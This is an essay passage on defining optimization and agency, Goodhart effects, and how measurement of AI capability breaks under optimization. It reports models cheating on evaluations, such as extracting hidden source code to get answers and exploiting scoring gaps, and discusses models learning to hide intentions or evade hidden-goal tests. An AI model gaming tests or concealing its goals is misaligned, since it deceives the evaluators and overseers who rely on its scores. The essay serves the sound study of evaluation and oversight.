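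Neth also calculates how much true value is lost by optimizing a proxy. In his example, the best possible true value is about 6.6, and maximizing happiness alone falls short of it by about 2.4. Finding and using the true measure is therefore worthwhile if doing so reduces value by less than that.

These results are about where the process ends, so stopping early may avoid the harm. Neth cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained AI systems on a simplified reward and saw outcomes improve and then get worse, as in the website example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works on limiting optimization for this reason. But people can stop in time only if they notice the decline and the system lets them switch it off.

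### Does agency have a True Name?

Mutual information shows that a concept can have a True Name, but one example is little reason to expect that agency has one. A LessWrong commenter compared trying to clarify "goal-directed optimizer" to trying to clarify "chair", and suspected that both are just convenient summaries. Another replied that AI agents obviously pursue goals already, since they follow people's instructions. That shows that the phrase applies to something, but the word "chair" does too. If a government taxed chairs, furniture makers would soon sell seats that fell just outside the legal definition, even though everyone could easily recognize them as chairs.

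Wentworth sets a demanding test for a True Name: researchers should show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect. For example, we could measure force by how far it stretches a spring, and one reason to trust that measure in new situations is that experiments keep confirming that force equals mass times acceleration. A comparable result about optimization might be that every system that satisfies the definition keeps pursuing its target in unfamiliar surroundings. This isn't true of Flint's definition, because it covers a ball in a valley, which stops heading for the same place when someone moves it to another valley.

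The idea of a True Name may also still lack the right definition. A reader suggested that robustness to optimization is a consequence of whatever makes something a True Name, rather than what makes it one. Wentworth basically agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

People who test AI systems already have this trouble with a much simpler concept, completing a task. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

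In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task does not allow. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

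| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The last estimate is more than twenty times the first. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. When a model copies the answer, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task, and no scoring rule can recover that evidence. Counting cheating as failure repairs the definition of success, but the testers then have to decide what counts as cheating and detect it. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the capabilities METR tests for were getting harder to measure by November.

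The same measure can be exact enough for one question and not for another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, a rise from 5 to 10 hours looks like a rise from 11.5 to 23, which is still one doubling. An error that would be serious when deciding whether a model has passed a ten-hour limit can therefore be tolerable when measuring how fast models are improving. Cheating could also distort the trend, because some models cheat much more than others.

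UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that in the security company Gray Swan's tests over 25 scenarios, models exploited gaps in the scoring at rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest rate may not be low enough when someone selects for high scores. If each attempt had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of containing an exploit, a thousand attempts would have a 99.97 per cent chance of containing at least one. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring attempt could easily be keeping one that contains an exploit.

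A score earned without cheating may still generalize badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. These figures are not comparable with METR's, because the tasks and models are different, but they suggest that a time horizon measured on one set of tasks poorly predicts how a model will do at other kinds of work.

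### How exact does a definition need to be?

A definition that only guides people's thinking can be wrong about many cases and still be useful. Flint's definition prompts an engineer to ask which disturbances a system can recover from, and that is a good question even if the definition also covers balls. The definition does harm only if it distracts from something more important.

A definition that people use to classify things has to be right about most of the cases they meet. How often it can acceptably be wrong depends on how rare the thing is. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 AI systems have a hidden goal, and a test misclassifies 1 per cent of the systems that have one and 1 per cent of those that don't. The test will detect nearly all of the 10, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven will be correct. That may be acceptable if checking an alarm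 takes little work. Odd cases that people rarely meet, such as Gettier cases, matter little for this use.

A definition must be much more exact when it becomes a target, because then it must not contain any serious error that the search can find and exploit. A test can become a target without anyone intending it. Suppose developers retrain a system until the test finds no hidden goal, and 9,900 of every 10,000 systems they produce have one. If the test misses 1 per cent of those and never flags a system without a hidden goal, 99 systems with a hidden goal will pass, along with 100 without one. So although the test detects 99 per cent of hidden goals, about half of the systems that pass it have one.

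The result could be worse if training rewards systems for passing. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

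So an odd case matters if a search could exploit it. Counting a bottle cap as an optimizer wastes a little of an inspector's time, but no system gains from the mistake. The Go player with a master behind him is more worrying. A test that checks whether removing a system would make a goal less fully achieved would miss two copies of an optimizer that were each ready to take over from the other, because the other would still achieve the goal if either were removed. The Go example depends on a master happening to stand behind the player, but engineers routinely keep backup copies of programs, and training that penalized whatever the test detected could favour systems with backups.
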